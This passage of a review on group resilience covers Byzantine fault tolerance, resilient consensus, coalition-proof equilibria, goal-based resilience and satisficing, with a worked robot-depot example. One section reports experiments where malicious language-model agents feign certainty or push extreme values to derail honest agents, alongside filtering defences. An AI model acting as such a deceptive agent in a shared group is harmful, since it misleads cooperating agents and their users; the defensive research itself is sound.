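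*Struggling With Change*, by Schweitzer, Christian Zingg and Giona Casiraghi, combines two quantities for this purpose. Robustness, R, is the strength of the group's existing structure. Adaptivity, A, is its ability to reach other states. If both run from 0 to 1, resilience is

R(1 − A) + A(1 − R).

A group with a robustness of 0.9 and an adaptivity of 0.1 scores 0.82 because it has a good structure and is unlikely to lose it. A group with the reverse values also scores 0.82, because it has little to lose and many ways to improve. If both values are 0.9, the score is 0.18 because constant change threatens a structure worth keeping. If both are 0.1, the score is also 0.18, because the group is in a bad state and cannot escape it.

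The formula captures a real trade-off, but it has odd consequences. When robustness is exactly 0.5, resilience is 0.5 regardless of adaptivity. A perfectly robust group with no adaptivity gets the highest possible score, 1, even though the paper argues that a group that cannot adapt is not resilient. The formula also counts robustness as good whatever the structure, so a rigid cartel would score very well.

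The paper applies these ideas to the developers of Gentoo, a free operating system. The data cover 45,086 task assignments among 8,591 people who reported or fixed faults between January 2003 and October 2008. For each 30-day period, the researchers built a network of who assigned tasks to whom. They counted the group as robust if its members had similar numbers of connections, and as adaptive if more people were assigning tasks than six months earlier.

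From October 2004, a developer the researchers call Alice became increasingly central and eventually assigned most of the tasks. Robustness fell because the group depended on her. Adaptivity rose at first because she involved more people in the work, but later it fell too. Alice suddenly left in March 2008, and the group struggled for several years before it worked as well as it once had.

According to the researchers, the group caused its own failure by becoming more efficient. Schweitzer adds in a keynote that every measure of the group's performance improved while its robustness declined. This resembles the trout fishery, where good catches continued until shortly before the collapse. The disturbance also came from inside the group, so a test that applies an outside shock would miss it.

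To explain the rise and fall, the researchers use a model with two equations:

dr/dt = α₁(1 − q) + γ₁r − γ₂r³ − β₁a and da/dt = α₂q − γ₃a + β₂r.

Here r and a are the logarithms of robustness and adaptivity, q is the share of the group's effort that goes into adaptivity, and the other letters are positive constants. Robustness promotes further robustness, up to a point, and also supports adaptivity, but adaptivity reduces robustness. For some values of the constants, the group repeatedly cycles through building a structure, becoming more flexible and losing the structure. By the paper's definition, a group is resilient in the long term only if it survives more than one cycle.

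The Gentoo data are compatible with this model, but they are weak evidence for it. They cover one group and roughly one cycle, and a model with this many adjustable constants could fit many curves. The model also missed a change in 2007, when the group temporarily suspended Alice.

The researchers define a collective as a group that pursues a common goal, and their measures do not include what individual members want. The earlier paper says the central manager left suddenly, but the keynote reports that conflicts over responsibilities and hierarchy led to her removal. If the keynote is right, partly conflicting goals helped cause the main event in the data, and a network of task assignments could show that she left but not why.

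### Whether to restore the past

Schweitzer's keynote argues that restoring the conditions that came before a breakdown is often the wrong aim, because those conditions may have produced it. Gentoo could have become efficient again by appointing another central manager, but it would also have depended on one person again. Instead, it recovered with tasks distributed more evenly.

The keynote gives the German railway Deutsche Bahn as another example. To look more profitable before a planned share sale, the company cut safety margins and backup capacity. Its performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Restoring the best figures from before the collapse would mean returning to a system with no reserves.

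Schweitzer distinguishes doing more of the same, such as raising subsidies each time an industry declines, from changing the system itself, such as removing all the industry's regulations and then deciding which ones it needs. He thinks changing the system is usually more promising, but accepts that it is much riskier and that nobody can know in advance which approach will work better.

Restoration still makes sense when an outside event has damaged an arrangement that worked well. If lightning destroys one of the depot's chargers, the firms should probably just replace it. The case for change is stronger if the charger failed because the robots overused it, since a new one would fail the same way. Even then, the firms may not agree on what to change. Batteries that robots can swap in seconds would end the competition for chargers, but firm A would have to help pay for them and would lose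 the advantage of its parking place.

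## Fault tolerance and coalition-proofness: resilience to a set number of misbehaving members

Researchers in distributed computing and network control judge a group's resilience by how many misbehaving members it can tolerate. A group tolerates F faults if the other members still succeed whenever up to F members fail, lie or break the rules. Unlike the four classical definitions, this one assumes that a disturbance can come from inside the group.

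The standard test problem is Byzantine agreement, in which a general and several soldiers must decide whether to attack or retreat, although some of them may be traitors. All loyal soldiers must reach the same decision, and it must match the general's preference if the general is loyal (Halpern, *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, 2008). Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in 1980 that tolerating F traitors requires at least 3F + 1 members, unless messages carry unforgeable signatures.

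Three robots therefore cannot tolerate even one liar. Suppose A tells C that the charger is free, but B tells C that A reported it broken. C cannot tell whether A gave B and C different reports or B is misquoting A.

### Resilient consensus

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, studied groups whose members must agree on a number, such as a sensor reading. If everyone simply averages the values they receive, one member can pull the whole group to any number by repeating it. To prevent this, each member applies the following rule in every round:

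1. It collects its neighbours' values.
2. Of the values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F lowest values below its own.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own.

Suppose the depot now has five robots, which need to agree on how many minutes a full charge takes. They all hear one another, and F is 1. Four honest robots measure 39, 44, 46 and 51 minutes, but the fifth falsely reports 100.

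| Robot's own value | Values it discards | Values it averages | New value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 39 | 100 | 39, 44, 46, 51 | 45 |
| 44 | 39, 100 | 44, 46, 51 | 47 |
| 46 | 39, 100 | 44, 46, 51 | 47 |
| 51 | 39, 100 | 44, 46, 51 | 47 |

The honest values were 12 minutes apart and are now 2 apart. If the fifth robot keeps reporting 100, the others settle at 47. Plain averaging would have moved all four to 56 in the first round, higher than any honest measurement, and eventually to 100.

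The rule limits a lie's influence but does not remove it. If the fifth robot reported 40 every time, the others would settle at about 43. LeBlanc and colleagues guarantee only that the honest members will agree on a value within the range of their initial values. This is enough for sensors, whose honest readings are usually close together.

### Which networks are robust enough

The rule fails in some networks because members discard too many values. Suppose eight robots form two teams of four. Each robot hears from everyone in its own team and from two robots in the other. One team starts at 40, the other at 50, and F is 2. Every robot discards the two values from the other team as extremes, so no robot ever changes its value, even though all eight are honest.

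To rule out such stalemates, LeBlanc and colleagues define a property called (r, s)-robustness. Take any two non-empty sets of members that do not overlap, and call a member "well informed" if it hears from at least r members outside its own set. The network is (r, s)-robust if at least one of these statements is true for every such pair:

- Every member of one set is well informed.
- Every member of the other set is well informed.
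- The two sets together contain at least s well-informed members.

If faulty members must send the same value to everyone, the rule works if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. For example, when one set holds the highest values and the other the lowest, a member that hears from F + 1 others outside its set keeps at least one of their values, because it discards at most F in that direction. If F + 1 members are in this position, at least one is honest and will move towards the values outside its set.

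When every member hears every other, the condition amounts to having at least 2F + 1 members. The minimum rises to 3F + 1, as in Byzantine agreement, if a faulty member can send different values to different neighbours. Three robots can therefore tolerate one liar if they all post their values on a shared noticeboard, but not if they send private messages. For example, if B's value is 40 and C's is 50, a lying A can send 30 to B and 60 to C. B then discards 30 and 50, C discards 40 and 60, and neither ever changes its value.

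Checking whether a large network is robust is slow, since LeBlanc and colleagues had no efficient alternative to examining every pair of sets. Building a robust network is easier, because an (F + 1, F + 1)-robust network remains so when a new member joins and listens to at least 2F + 1 others. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) expresses the definition in Coq, a program that checks proofs.

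### Coalitions that gain by deviating

Resilient consensus divides members into those who follow the rule and those who may do anything. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) instead assumes that most members will follow a plan only if it serves their own interests.

A joint plan is a k-resilient equilibrium if no coalition of up to k members can change its behaviour in a way that makes any of them better off. Let σ be the plan, C a coalition, τ_C anything else its members might do, and uᵢ the payoff of member i. The condition is

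uᵢ(σ_C, σ_−C) ≥ uᵢ(τ_C, σ_−C) for every C of at most k members, every τ_C and every i in C,

where σ_−C is what everyone outside the coalition does under the plan. A 1-resilient equilibrium is simply a Nash equilibrium.

The earlier deadlock, in which robots A and C both overstay at the charger, is a Nash equilibrium and was favoured by basin stability, but it is not 2-resilient. Neither robot gains by taking turns while the other overstays, but if both switch, each goes from 5 parcels an hour to 10. Taking turns is 2-resilient, because no deviation gives either robot more than 10.

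In larger groups, a coalition can also gain at other members' expense. In a version of Halpern's example for three firms, each chooses between a shared rota and a private deal:

| Choices | Payoffs |
| --- | --- |
| All three choose the rota | 1 each |
| Exactly two choose the private deal | 2 for each of those two, 0 for the third |
| Anything else | 0 each |

The rota is a Nash equilibrium, because a firm that chooses the private deal alone gets nothing. It is not 2-resilient, since any two firms can double their payoffs by choosing the deal together.

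No combination of fixed choices in this game is 2-resilient. Once two firms have a deal, the third can form a coalition with one of them and take that firm's place in the deal. The replaced firm loses, but the third firm gains, and a plan fails the test if any member of the coalition gains. Abraham and colleagues made the test this strict because one member may control, threaten or pay another.

Resilience also depends on whether coalition members can talk to one another. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) gives a game in which such communication can destroy an equilibrium that would otherwise be 3-resilient.

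### Members who behave arbitrarily

Some members may deviate even if they gain nothing. Abraham and colleagues call a plan t-immune if no other member ends up worse off when up to t members deviate in any way. Taking turns is 2-resilient but not 1-immune, because if a software fault makes A overstay, C drops from 10 parcels an hour to 2.

Arbitrary behaviour can be harmless and rational. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, almost 70% of users shared no files, while the top 1% of sharing computers provided nearly half of all responses. A designer who assumed that everyone was selfish would not have expected such heavy sharing, but the people responsible may have enjoyed providing files.

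A plan that combines both properties is (k, t)-robust: coalitions of up to k members gain nothing by deviating, even if t others behave arbitrarily, and those t cannot harm the rest. Such plans do not exist in every game, but they exist more often when the group has a mediator everyone trusts. According to Halpern, a group of more than 3k + 3t members can replace the mediator by talking among themselves, without knowing each other's payoffs. For k = 1 and t = 1, this takes at least seven members. With cryptography and a trusted system of public keys, three members are enough in that case for an approximate version, in which a member could gain only a tiny amount by deviating.

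A well-designed secret-sharing protocol can remove the reward for cheating. Suppose three firms each hold one part of an access code and need all three parts to read it. Each firm wants the code but would prefer to be the only one with it, so it is tempted to collect the others' parts and withhold its own.

Abraham and colleagues have the firms exchange parts over several rounds, most of which are dummies. Nobody can tell whether a round is genuine until all the parts are visible, and the exchange ends for good if anyone withholds a part. Suppose the code is worth 10 to a firm if everyone has it, 40 if only that firm does, and 0 if nobody does. If one round in four is genuine, withholding is worth ¼ × 40 = 10 on average, so the firm gains nothing by it. Two firms cannot avoid this by working together, because they still need the third part. But whoever sets the share of genuine rounds must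 know roughly how much the firms value having the code to themselves.

### Experiments with language-model agents

Groups of language-model agents often fail to agree even when nobody misbehaves. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another, but only 41.6% of 600 runs without faulty agents ended in valid agreement. The larger of two models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Warning agents that some members might be malicious lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. When faulty agents took part, they mostly prevented agreement rather than steering the group to a bad value.

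A filter can solve much of this problem. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave 15 honest agents a similar task and removed the highest and lowest proposals before the agents saw them. In one test, the filter was set for six faulty agents, although there were none, two or four. The honest agents agreed in every run with the filter, but in only 60%, 30% and 20% of runs without it, respectively. Each setting had only ten runs, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

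The test favoured the filter, because the faulty agents did not know about it and pushed towards the extremes. As the five-robot example shows, a liar that stays within the range of honest values would be harder to stop. Both studies also used small models, so their failure rates may not apply to the strongest current models.

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared ways of organising agents that work on a task together. They made one agent faulty in each of six systems, which ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o.

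| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average loss of performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical | Some discuss the task, under a higher-level agent | 5.5% |
| Flat | All discuss it as equals | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues think hierarchies did best because the higher-level agent saw several versions of each answer. This is plausible, but the type of task may explain part of the difference. Both hierarchical systems did all four tasks, while one of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones did only coding. Faulty agents reduced performance by 22.6% in coding, compared with 9.9% in mathematics, 5.4% in judging texts and 4.7% in translation.

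Hierarchies also depend on the agent in charge. In two systems, errors by the agent giving instructions did more damage than errors by the agent carrying them out. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) points out that several faulty leaders in a row can also greatly delay a decision. Its leaderless alternative combines scores from several evaluators, but most of them must be honest.

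Having agents and an inspector check the work reduced the losses. In one linear system, a faulty agent lowered the coding score from 76.2 to 43.3. Huang and colleagues then told the agents to challenge each other's output and added an inspector to correct their messages. The score rose to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. However, the inspector was never faulty.

It matters how agents decide whom to trust. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, compared two methods in groups of seven. In one, agents relied on the confidence that others reported, and the faulty agents always claimed to be certain. In the other, each agent scored the answers itself, discarded up to three that scored lower than its own, and then revised its answer. The table shows how often the strong honest agents were right before and after the discussion, when all seven agents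 could hear one another:

| Strong agents and test | Relying on reported confidence | Scoring answers themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, commonsense questions | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, competition mathematics | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, competition mathematics | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

The first two groups had one malicious agent and two weaker honest ones, and the third had three malicious agents. Scoring prevented a collapse, but the strong agents would still have done slightly better by ignoring the others. The weaker honest agents gained 3 to 5 percentage points. Lee and colleagues note that the method depends on good judgement, since an overconfident agent may discard correct answers. They also tested only one kind of attack.

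In all four experiments, the honest agents either shared a task or did not care about the outcome. The results are good evidence that filtering and checking can protect a group from bad information, but they do not show how honest agents with conflicting goals would behave.

### Choosing the number of deviators

These guarantees hold whatever the faulty members do, so designers don't have to predict their behaviour, but they do have to set a limit on how many there will be. Prorok and colleagues would class a guarantee against a threat of known size as a form of robustness, because they reserve "resilience" for disturbances that nobody has modelled.

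A limit on the number of faults is easier to justify when members fail independently. Suppose a group of ten can tolerate three faults, and each member has a 5% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than three fail is about 0.1%. But suppose all ten would deviate for the same reason, such as a sudden power shortage, which has a 5% chance of arising that day. Then the chance that more than three deviate is also 5%, about 50 times higher.

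Faults can also spread from member to member. Hand and Watson (2025), in *Faulted Agent Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 40 drones in which infected members tried to infect others. A single infection could eventually reach the whole group, so a system designed to tolerate any fixed number of faulty drones below 40 would not have been safe. Two strategies borrowed from ants made this spread much less common. One kept drones in separate areas, and the other had drones near the base communicate less often and resist infectious messages better. But restricting communication also made it harder for the drones to share what they had found.

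### Faulty members and members with different goals

The approach also needs a clear line between correct and faulty behaviour. In the first round, three of the four honest robots discarded 39 along with the false 100. This is sensible if 39 is an inaccurate measurement. But if the numbers are the charging times that the robots' owners want, and 39 comes from a firm whose small batteries need only 39 minutes, the rule treats a legitimate minority interest the same way as a lie.

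In distributed optimisation, each of n members has a cost for every possible decision, and the honest members want to minimise their total cost. According to *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021), they can do this exactly despite f faulty members if and only if the costs satisfy 2f-redundancy. This means that removing up to f members from any group of n − f does not change which decisions minimise the group's total cost.

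With three firms and one possible fault, we start with any two firms and may remove one. The best decisions for each firm alone must therefore also be the best for any pair, so the firms cannot disagree about what is best.

*A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) points out that redundancy often occurs naturally in sensing and machine learning. Redundancy is much less likely among firms competing for a charger. *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* (2020) offers a lower standard, "weak resilience", for members whose costs are independent. A group can meet this standard if the faulty members are a minority and no cost is negative.

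The game-theoretic version suits mixed-motive groups better because it lets every member have its own goals and doesn't label any of them as faulty in advance. However, it ignores the size of the gains and losses from deviation. A plan fails k-resilience if one member could gain even a hundredth of a parcel, and it fails t-immunity if another could lose that much.

*Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) relaxes the second test by allowing the other members to lose up to an amount r. When the depot has one charger and C overstays, A loses 5 parcels an hour and B loses 2, so this deviation is acceptable if r is 5 but not if r is 4. Someone still has to choose r, and the same loss can affect firms very differently. A loss of 5 parcels leaves firm A with 11 an hour, but it would halve firm B's deliveries.

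## Goal-based resilience and the resilience game

An agent has goal-based resilience if it can still reach its goal in time after a disturbance, even if it never returns to an earlier state. If the depot must deliver 200 parcels in a day, it is resilient if it slows down permanently but still delivers all 200, but it is not resilient if it returns to its normal rate and misses the target.

Many tasks have no steady level of performance to return to. In *Resilience in Robotic Collectives*, Leaf gives the example of robots that pollinate a field of flowers. The number of flowers in bloom keeps changing, so a stable measure of performance would not show how well the robots are doing. The number of flowers still to pollinate should fall as the robots work, and should not go back up.

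### Competence and resilience

Leaf and colleagues base their formal definition on what an agent can do. An agent observes only part of the world, controls only some of what happens in it and has limited memory. Within these limits, its algorithm (the rules that turn what it senses into actions) can produce a set of trajectories, which they call its behaviour potential. The term comes from *Autonomy Reconsidered*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, who used it to measure how far an agent fulfils its potential.

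A goal, G, is a test that every trajectory either passes or fails, such as reaching a place, avoiding a danger zone or scoring above a threshold. "Use the best possible route" is not a goal in this sense, because it compares the agent's algorithm with every other algorithm. "Operate for as long as possible" is not one either, because it sets no definite time. They can be replaced with goals such as "score at least 90" and "operate for at least ten hours".

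An agent with algorithm X that starts in state s₀ is competent if

P(G | s₀; t, X) ≥ θ,

where t is the deadline and θ is the required probability of success. The agent is resilient to a disturbance δ if it meets the same standard when δ occurs:

P(G | s₀, δ; t, X) ≥ θ.

Suppose the depot has eight hours to deliver its 200 parcels and θ is 0.9. If it succeeds on 97% of ordinary days, it is competent. If it also succeeds on 92% of the days when a charger fails, it is resilient to that failure, but at 85% it would not be.

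The threshold has some odd effects. A fall from 97% to 90% counts as resilience, while a fall from 90% to 89% does not. The agent also doesn't have to be competent beforehand. A robot that normally fails to leave a building is resilient to a door being opened if the open door lets it succeed.

Leaf and colleagues distinguish five types of disturbance:

| Type | What changes | Example at the depot |
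| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablation | Some states, actions or transitions disappear | A charger fails |
| Addition | New states, actions or transitions appear | The firms install a third charger |
| Distortion | The same things can happen, but with different probabilities | A charger becomes unreliable |
| Shift | Several of the above happen together | One charger fails and the other becomes unreliable |
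| Transformation | The goal changes | Customers want punctuality instead of volume |

The definition covers the first four. None of the types is specific to other agents. From robot A's point of view, C's overstaying at the charger is just an ablation or a distortion, since A can no longer charge at some times or is less likely to. This description is enough to calculate whether A will reach its goal, but it does not show why C changed its behaviour or whether C will change it again.

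### Power and efficiency in a maze

The formula gives only a yes or a no, so Leaf and colleagues add two measures for comparing algorithms. Power is the highest probability of success that an algorithm reaches by a given time. Efficiency measures how soon it reaches the threshold θ. If it first does so at time t_sat, and T_max is the latest time that matters, efficiency is

(T_max − t_sat) / T_max.

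Efficiency is 1 if the algorithm meets the threshold immediately and 0 if it never does. When several disturbances are possible, an analyst can use the worst or the average value of each measure.

The first case study applies these measures to a simulated robot in a maze with two exits. Roadblocks may close either exit, and a normally shut door may open onto a new route. The robot moves one cell per step and has ten slots of memory.

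One algorithm, the planner, searches its map for the shortest path and follows it. If it meets an unexpected wall, it plans again. It needs a memory slot for every cell on its path, so it can consider only short routes. The other algorithm, the explorer, searches by moving through the maze. It needs a slot only for each intersection on its path, and no path in the maze has more than ten intersections, so it can reach every cell.

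There are eight combinations of roadblocks and door, but in one of them no exit is reachable. The other seven turn out as follows:

| Condition | Number of combinations | Planner | Explorer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exit 2 open | 4 | Gets out | Gets out in 10 steps |
| Only exit 1 open | 2 | Gets out | Gets out in 25 steps |
| Both exits closed, door open | 1 | Never gets out | Gets out in 31 steps |

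T_max is 49 steps, the length of a path through every cell. The planner's worst-case efficiency is 0, because in one combination it never succeeds. The explorer's is (49 − 31)/49, or about 37%.

The averages are less one-sided. If all seven combinations are equally likely, the planner's probability of success levels off at 6/7, or about 0.86. It gets there sooner than the explorer, so for any threshold below about 0.85 the planner is more efficient on average. For higher thresholds only the explorer succeeds. The planner also has the higher average power until step 31, and the explorer does from then on.

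These results depend on which disturbances the analyst includes and how likely they are. If the combination that makes the planner fail had a 1% chance instead of one in seven, the planner's average power would level off at 0.99, and few designers would prefer the explorer. If the analyst included the eighth combination, both algorithms would have a worst-case efficiency of 0.

### Optimal routes and alternatives

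The second case study proves a version of the same trade-off. One agent always takes the shortest path to a goal. Another usually does the same but sometimes picks a different action at random. Without a disturbance, the first agent's probability of success is at least as high as the second's at every moment, which Leaf and colleagues call dominance. But if a disturbance removes one of the connections that the first agent relies on, that agent can never reach a goal from at least one starting state, while the second still has some chance.

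For example, suppose the best road out of a junction is closed. A robot that always chooses the best road will try it forever. One that chooses the best road 90% of the time and a detour 10% of the time has an 88% chance of leaving the junction within 20 tries.

The theorem is weaker than this example may suggest. It applies to a starting state that the lost connection cuts off, and the first agent may still do better from every other starting state. "Some chance" can also be far below any useful threshold. The proof assumes that another way to a goal exists, so the random robot would also get stuck in a corridor with one exit.

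The third case study is the robot collective that has to choose the best of four sites and loses up to half its members. When the best site was the farthest from the hub, the basic algorithm chose correctly within two hours of simulated time in at most 8% of trials. The modified algorithm, which makes robots wait before recruiting others to a poor site, did so in 46–86%. When the best site was the nearest, the basic algorithm usually did better. With 200 robots and no losses, its success rate was 20 percentage points higher.

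Losing robots changed these figures very little, which is why Leaf and colleagues call both algorithms resilient. By their own formula, however, the basic algorithm is not resilient in the harder arrangements, because after losing robots it never reached 50%, the value of θ they used when they measured efficiency. The formula requires performance to be good enough, but they call the algorithm resilient because the disturbance made little difference to its performance, which would also be true of an algorithm that always fails.

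### From one goal to several

The single-agent definition can apply to a group if its members share a goal. Vistbakka, Pereverzeva and Troubitsyna take this approach in *Formal reasoning about resilient goal-oriented multi-agent systems*, where they define the goals of the whole system and the constraints that allow its agents to reconfigure themselves to achieve those goals.

A mixed-motive group has no single G to put in the formula. Suppose one charger is broken for a whole eight-hour day and the robots keep taking turns. They deliver 128, 80 and 32 parcels, 240 in total. The depot is resilient if the goal is 200 parcels in total. If each firm's goal is 60 parcels of its own, A and B are resilient and C is not.

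C's failure gives it a reason to act, and its action may change the answers for A and B. Reporting all the answers would not account for this, so Goodrich and colleagues replace the single test of success with a game.

### One game for each disturbance

In the resilience game, every outside disturbance defines a separate game. The agents and the joint plans are the same in each, but the payoffs differ. A joint plan is an equilibrium of the resilience game only if it is an equilibrium in every one of these games. If D is the set of disturbances and uᵢ(σ, δ) is agent i's expected payoff from plan σ under disturbance δ, the condition for agents that maximise their payoffs is

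uᵢ(σ, δ) ≥ uᵢ(τᵢ, σ_−i, δ) for every δ in D, every agent i and every τᵢ,

where τᵢ is anything else that i might do and σ_−i is what the others do under the plan.

Suppose that, at the depot, D contains the case where both chargers work and the case where only one does. Taking turns is a Nash equilibrium of the game with two working chargers, but not of the game with one, because C gains there by overstaying. Taking turns is therefore not an equilibrium of the resilience game.

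Requiring a plan to pass in every game is strict. A plan that holds up under 19 disturbances but fails under a twentieth does not qualify, even if the twentieth is extremely unlikely. One could relax this by requiring an equilibrium only in a set of games with a total probability of at least 95%, much as θ allows a single agent to fail sometimes.

The requirement is easier to meet if a plan can specify different behaviour for different disturbances. Suppose the firms agree that when a charger fails, A will pay C the fees for 4 parcels an hour for as long as C takes turns. A then keeps the fees for 12 parcels and C receives the fees for 8. If C overstays, it loses the payment and earns the fees for only 7. If A stops paying, C will overstay and A will keep the fees for only 11. Neither firm gains by breaking this agreement, so the new plan can pass in both games if no other deviation is profitable.

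The firms can make such an agreement only for disturbances they have thought of. The same applies to the resilience game, because somebody has to list the disturbances that D contains. Goodrich and colleagues want robots to cope with unknown events, but a plan that is an equilibrium for every listed disturbance may fail under an unlisted one.

### Three sales agents and 80 customers

Goodrich and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated market of 80 customers linked in a social network. Three sales agents each promote one technology, labeled blue, magenta or cyan. Each technology starts with one early adopter, located in the area of the network assigned to its agent. An agent does best when many customers choose its technology, so the fair result is about 33% each. But all three also benefit from working in a way that gets as many customers as possible to choose one of the technologies.

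A customer adopts a technology once enough neighbours have done so, and an agent counts as a neighbour while it is making a sales pitch. The threshold can be one, two or three neighbours, or 15%, 25%, 35% or 45% of them. It is normally two neighbours, and the outside disturbance is a change to another threshold.

The experiment compares five joint plans:

| Joint plan | What the agents do |
| --- | --- |
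| Cooperate | Each sells to well-connected customers in its own area |
| Team up | They move through one another's areas together and coordinate their sales calls |
| Cooperate, cyan defects | Blue and magenta cooperate, while cyan sells to anyone |
| Team up, cyan defects | Blue and magenta team up, while cyan sells to anyone |
| All defect | Each sells to anyone |

Goodrich and colleagues first considered agents that seek a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which each agent maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs about what it cannot observe. These agents had a reason to defect from both cooperative plans under all seven rules. When all of them defected, fewer customers adopted any technology, and under the difficult rules the result was very inefficient.

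They then considered agents that seek a satisficing equilibrium, in which every agent gets at least its aspiration level, the payoff it regards as good enough. Under the normal rule, such agents had no reason to defect from either plan. Under the other rules, the payoffs from teaming up fell but stayed above the aspiration level, so the agents still had no reason to change. But the payoffs from cooperating in separate areas fell below that level when customers needed three neighbours or 45% of their neighbours, which gave the agents a reason to try something else. They still had no reason to defect, apparently because defecting would not have raised their payoffs above the aspiration level either.

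For satisficing agents, teaming up is an equilibrium of the resilience game. Cooperating in separate areas qualifies under only five of the seven rules. Goodrich and colleagues conclude that cooperating agents are more likely to be resilient if they satisfice, as long as their aspirations are not too high.

The experiment only partly illustrates the paper's idea of a cascade. Agents that maximise their payoffs would defect even under the normal rule, so the disturbance does not cause their cooperation to break down. The satisficing agents who cooperate in separate areas are the clearest case of an outside disturbance creating a reason to change.

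In the five plans, cyan is the only agent that defects alone, although blue and magenta start in different parts of the network and might do better or worse by defecting. No plan has two agents defecting while the third cooperates, so the experiment cannot show whether "all defect" is an equilibrium. If it is, it would be resilient under the definition despite its poor results. The paper is a three-page abstract with only this one simulated market. That is enough to show that the agents' attitudes matter, but not how often satisficing would protect a group.

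### Where satisficing equilibrium comes from

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to describe how a single decision-maker who cannot examine every option stops searching at the first one that is good enough. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) applied the idea to two players who meet repeatedly in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Each player keeps its current action if the payoff meets its aspiration and may switch if it does not. Aspirations gradually adjust to experience, with occasional small random changes. If aspirations adjust slowly enough and the random changes are rare, both players end up cooperating most of the time.

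For satisficing equilibrium, the resilience-game paper cites Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, who extended this method to larger groups with more choices. In their game, each of N agents divides M units of a resource between a selfish goal and a group goal. If an agent contributes c units and the average contribution is m, its payoff is

(m − kc) / (M(1 − k)), with k between 1/N and 1.

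With two agents and k = 0.6, the payoffs for contributing everything or nothing are:

| | Second contributes everything | Second contributes nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First contributes everything | 1 each | First −0.25, second 1.25 |
| First contributes nothing | First 1.25, second −0.25 | 0 each |

Contributing nothing is always better for the individual, so the only Nash equilibrium gives both agents 0.

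A satisficing agent repeats its last choice if its payoff R was at least its aspiration α, and otherwise chooses at random. It then changes its aspiration to λα + (1 − λ)R. If λ is 0.99, the aspiration moves 1% of the way towards the latest payoff each round.

In one example, aspirations start at 1.5 and 2, above anything the agents can get, so both agents are dissatisfied and choose at random while their aspirations fall. Once both aspirations are between 0 and 1, mutual contribution satisfies both agents. If one exploits the other, the exploited agent gets −0.25 and keeps changing its choice, so that outcome does not last. Mutual contribution is therefore likely to be the first result that satisfies both. But if both aspirations start at −0.5, every result is good enough, so the agents keep their first choices. High initial aspirations help learning agents find a good plan, but in the resilience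 game aspirations must be modest for agents to stay with that plan.

In simulations with two agents, satisficing produced average payoffs close to those of full cooperation when there were few choices, and payoffs remained fairly high with more. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, usually led to the Nash equilibrium. Satisficing also gives an agent some protection against exploitation. If the other agents never contribute, a satisficing agent will keep lowering its aspiration and probably stop contributing too, although a coalition of clever agents could still manipulate it.

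The method worked less well in larger groups. With ten agents and a moderate number of choices, the average payoff fell towards 0.5, what agents would get by choosing at random. This is a reason for caution about the sales experiment, which had only three agents.

### How much depends on aspirations

Satisficing makes the resilience game much simpler. A plan σ is resilient if every agent i gets at least its aspiration level αᵢ under every disturbance δ, that is, if uᵢ(σ, δ) ≥ αᵢ. If each agent's payoff is its probability of reaching its goal, and its aspiration level is its own threshold θ, this is the single-agent definition applied to every agent. What an agent could gain by deviating no longer matters, but only on the assumption that an agent whose payoff meets its aspiration level will not seek more.

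This assumption is reasonable for some agents. A designer can program a robot to stop searching once it meets a target, and a firm may not think a small gain is worth a dispute with its neighbours. It is less reasonable if the agents' owners can reprogram them, because once firm C notices that it gains when its robot overstays, it loses nothing by raising the robot's target.

Even if the assumption holds, the result depends heavily on the level. In the sales market, three agents that each want 30% of the customers can all be satisfied, but three that each want 40% cannot, because they would need 120% between them. At the depot with one charger, taking turns gives the firms 16, 10 and 4 parcels an hour, while C's overstaying gives them 11, 8 and 7. If every firm has the same aspiration, the results are:

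| Aspiration in parcels per hour | Does taking turns satisfy every firm? | Does C's overstaying satisfy every firm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes |
| 8 | No | No |

At an aspiration of 4, both plans are stable, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either. At 5, the only stable plan delivers 26 parcels in total instead of 30, but divides them more equally. At 8, neither plan is stable. The resilience game does not address whether a stable plan is fair or productive.

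Two decades earlier, Goodrich co-wrote one of the strongest criticisms of aspiration levels. *Satisficing Equilibria* (Stirling, Goodrich and Packard, 2002) argues that such levels are arbitrary. If they are too low, the agents give up performance needlessly, and if they are too high, there may be no solution. Setting a level that is both ambitious and achievable requires first finding out what is possible, which satisficing is meant to avoid.

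Stirling and Moon point out in *A Praxeology for Rational Negotiation* that what is satisfactory for one agent may also depend on what is satisfactory for another. Firm C might accept 4 parcels an hour if every firm got 4, but refuse 4 if firm A got 16. A fixed aspiration αᵢ cannot express this dependence.

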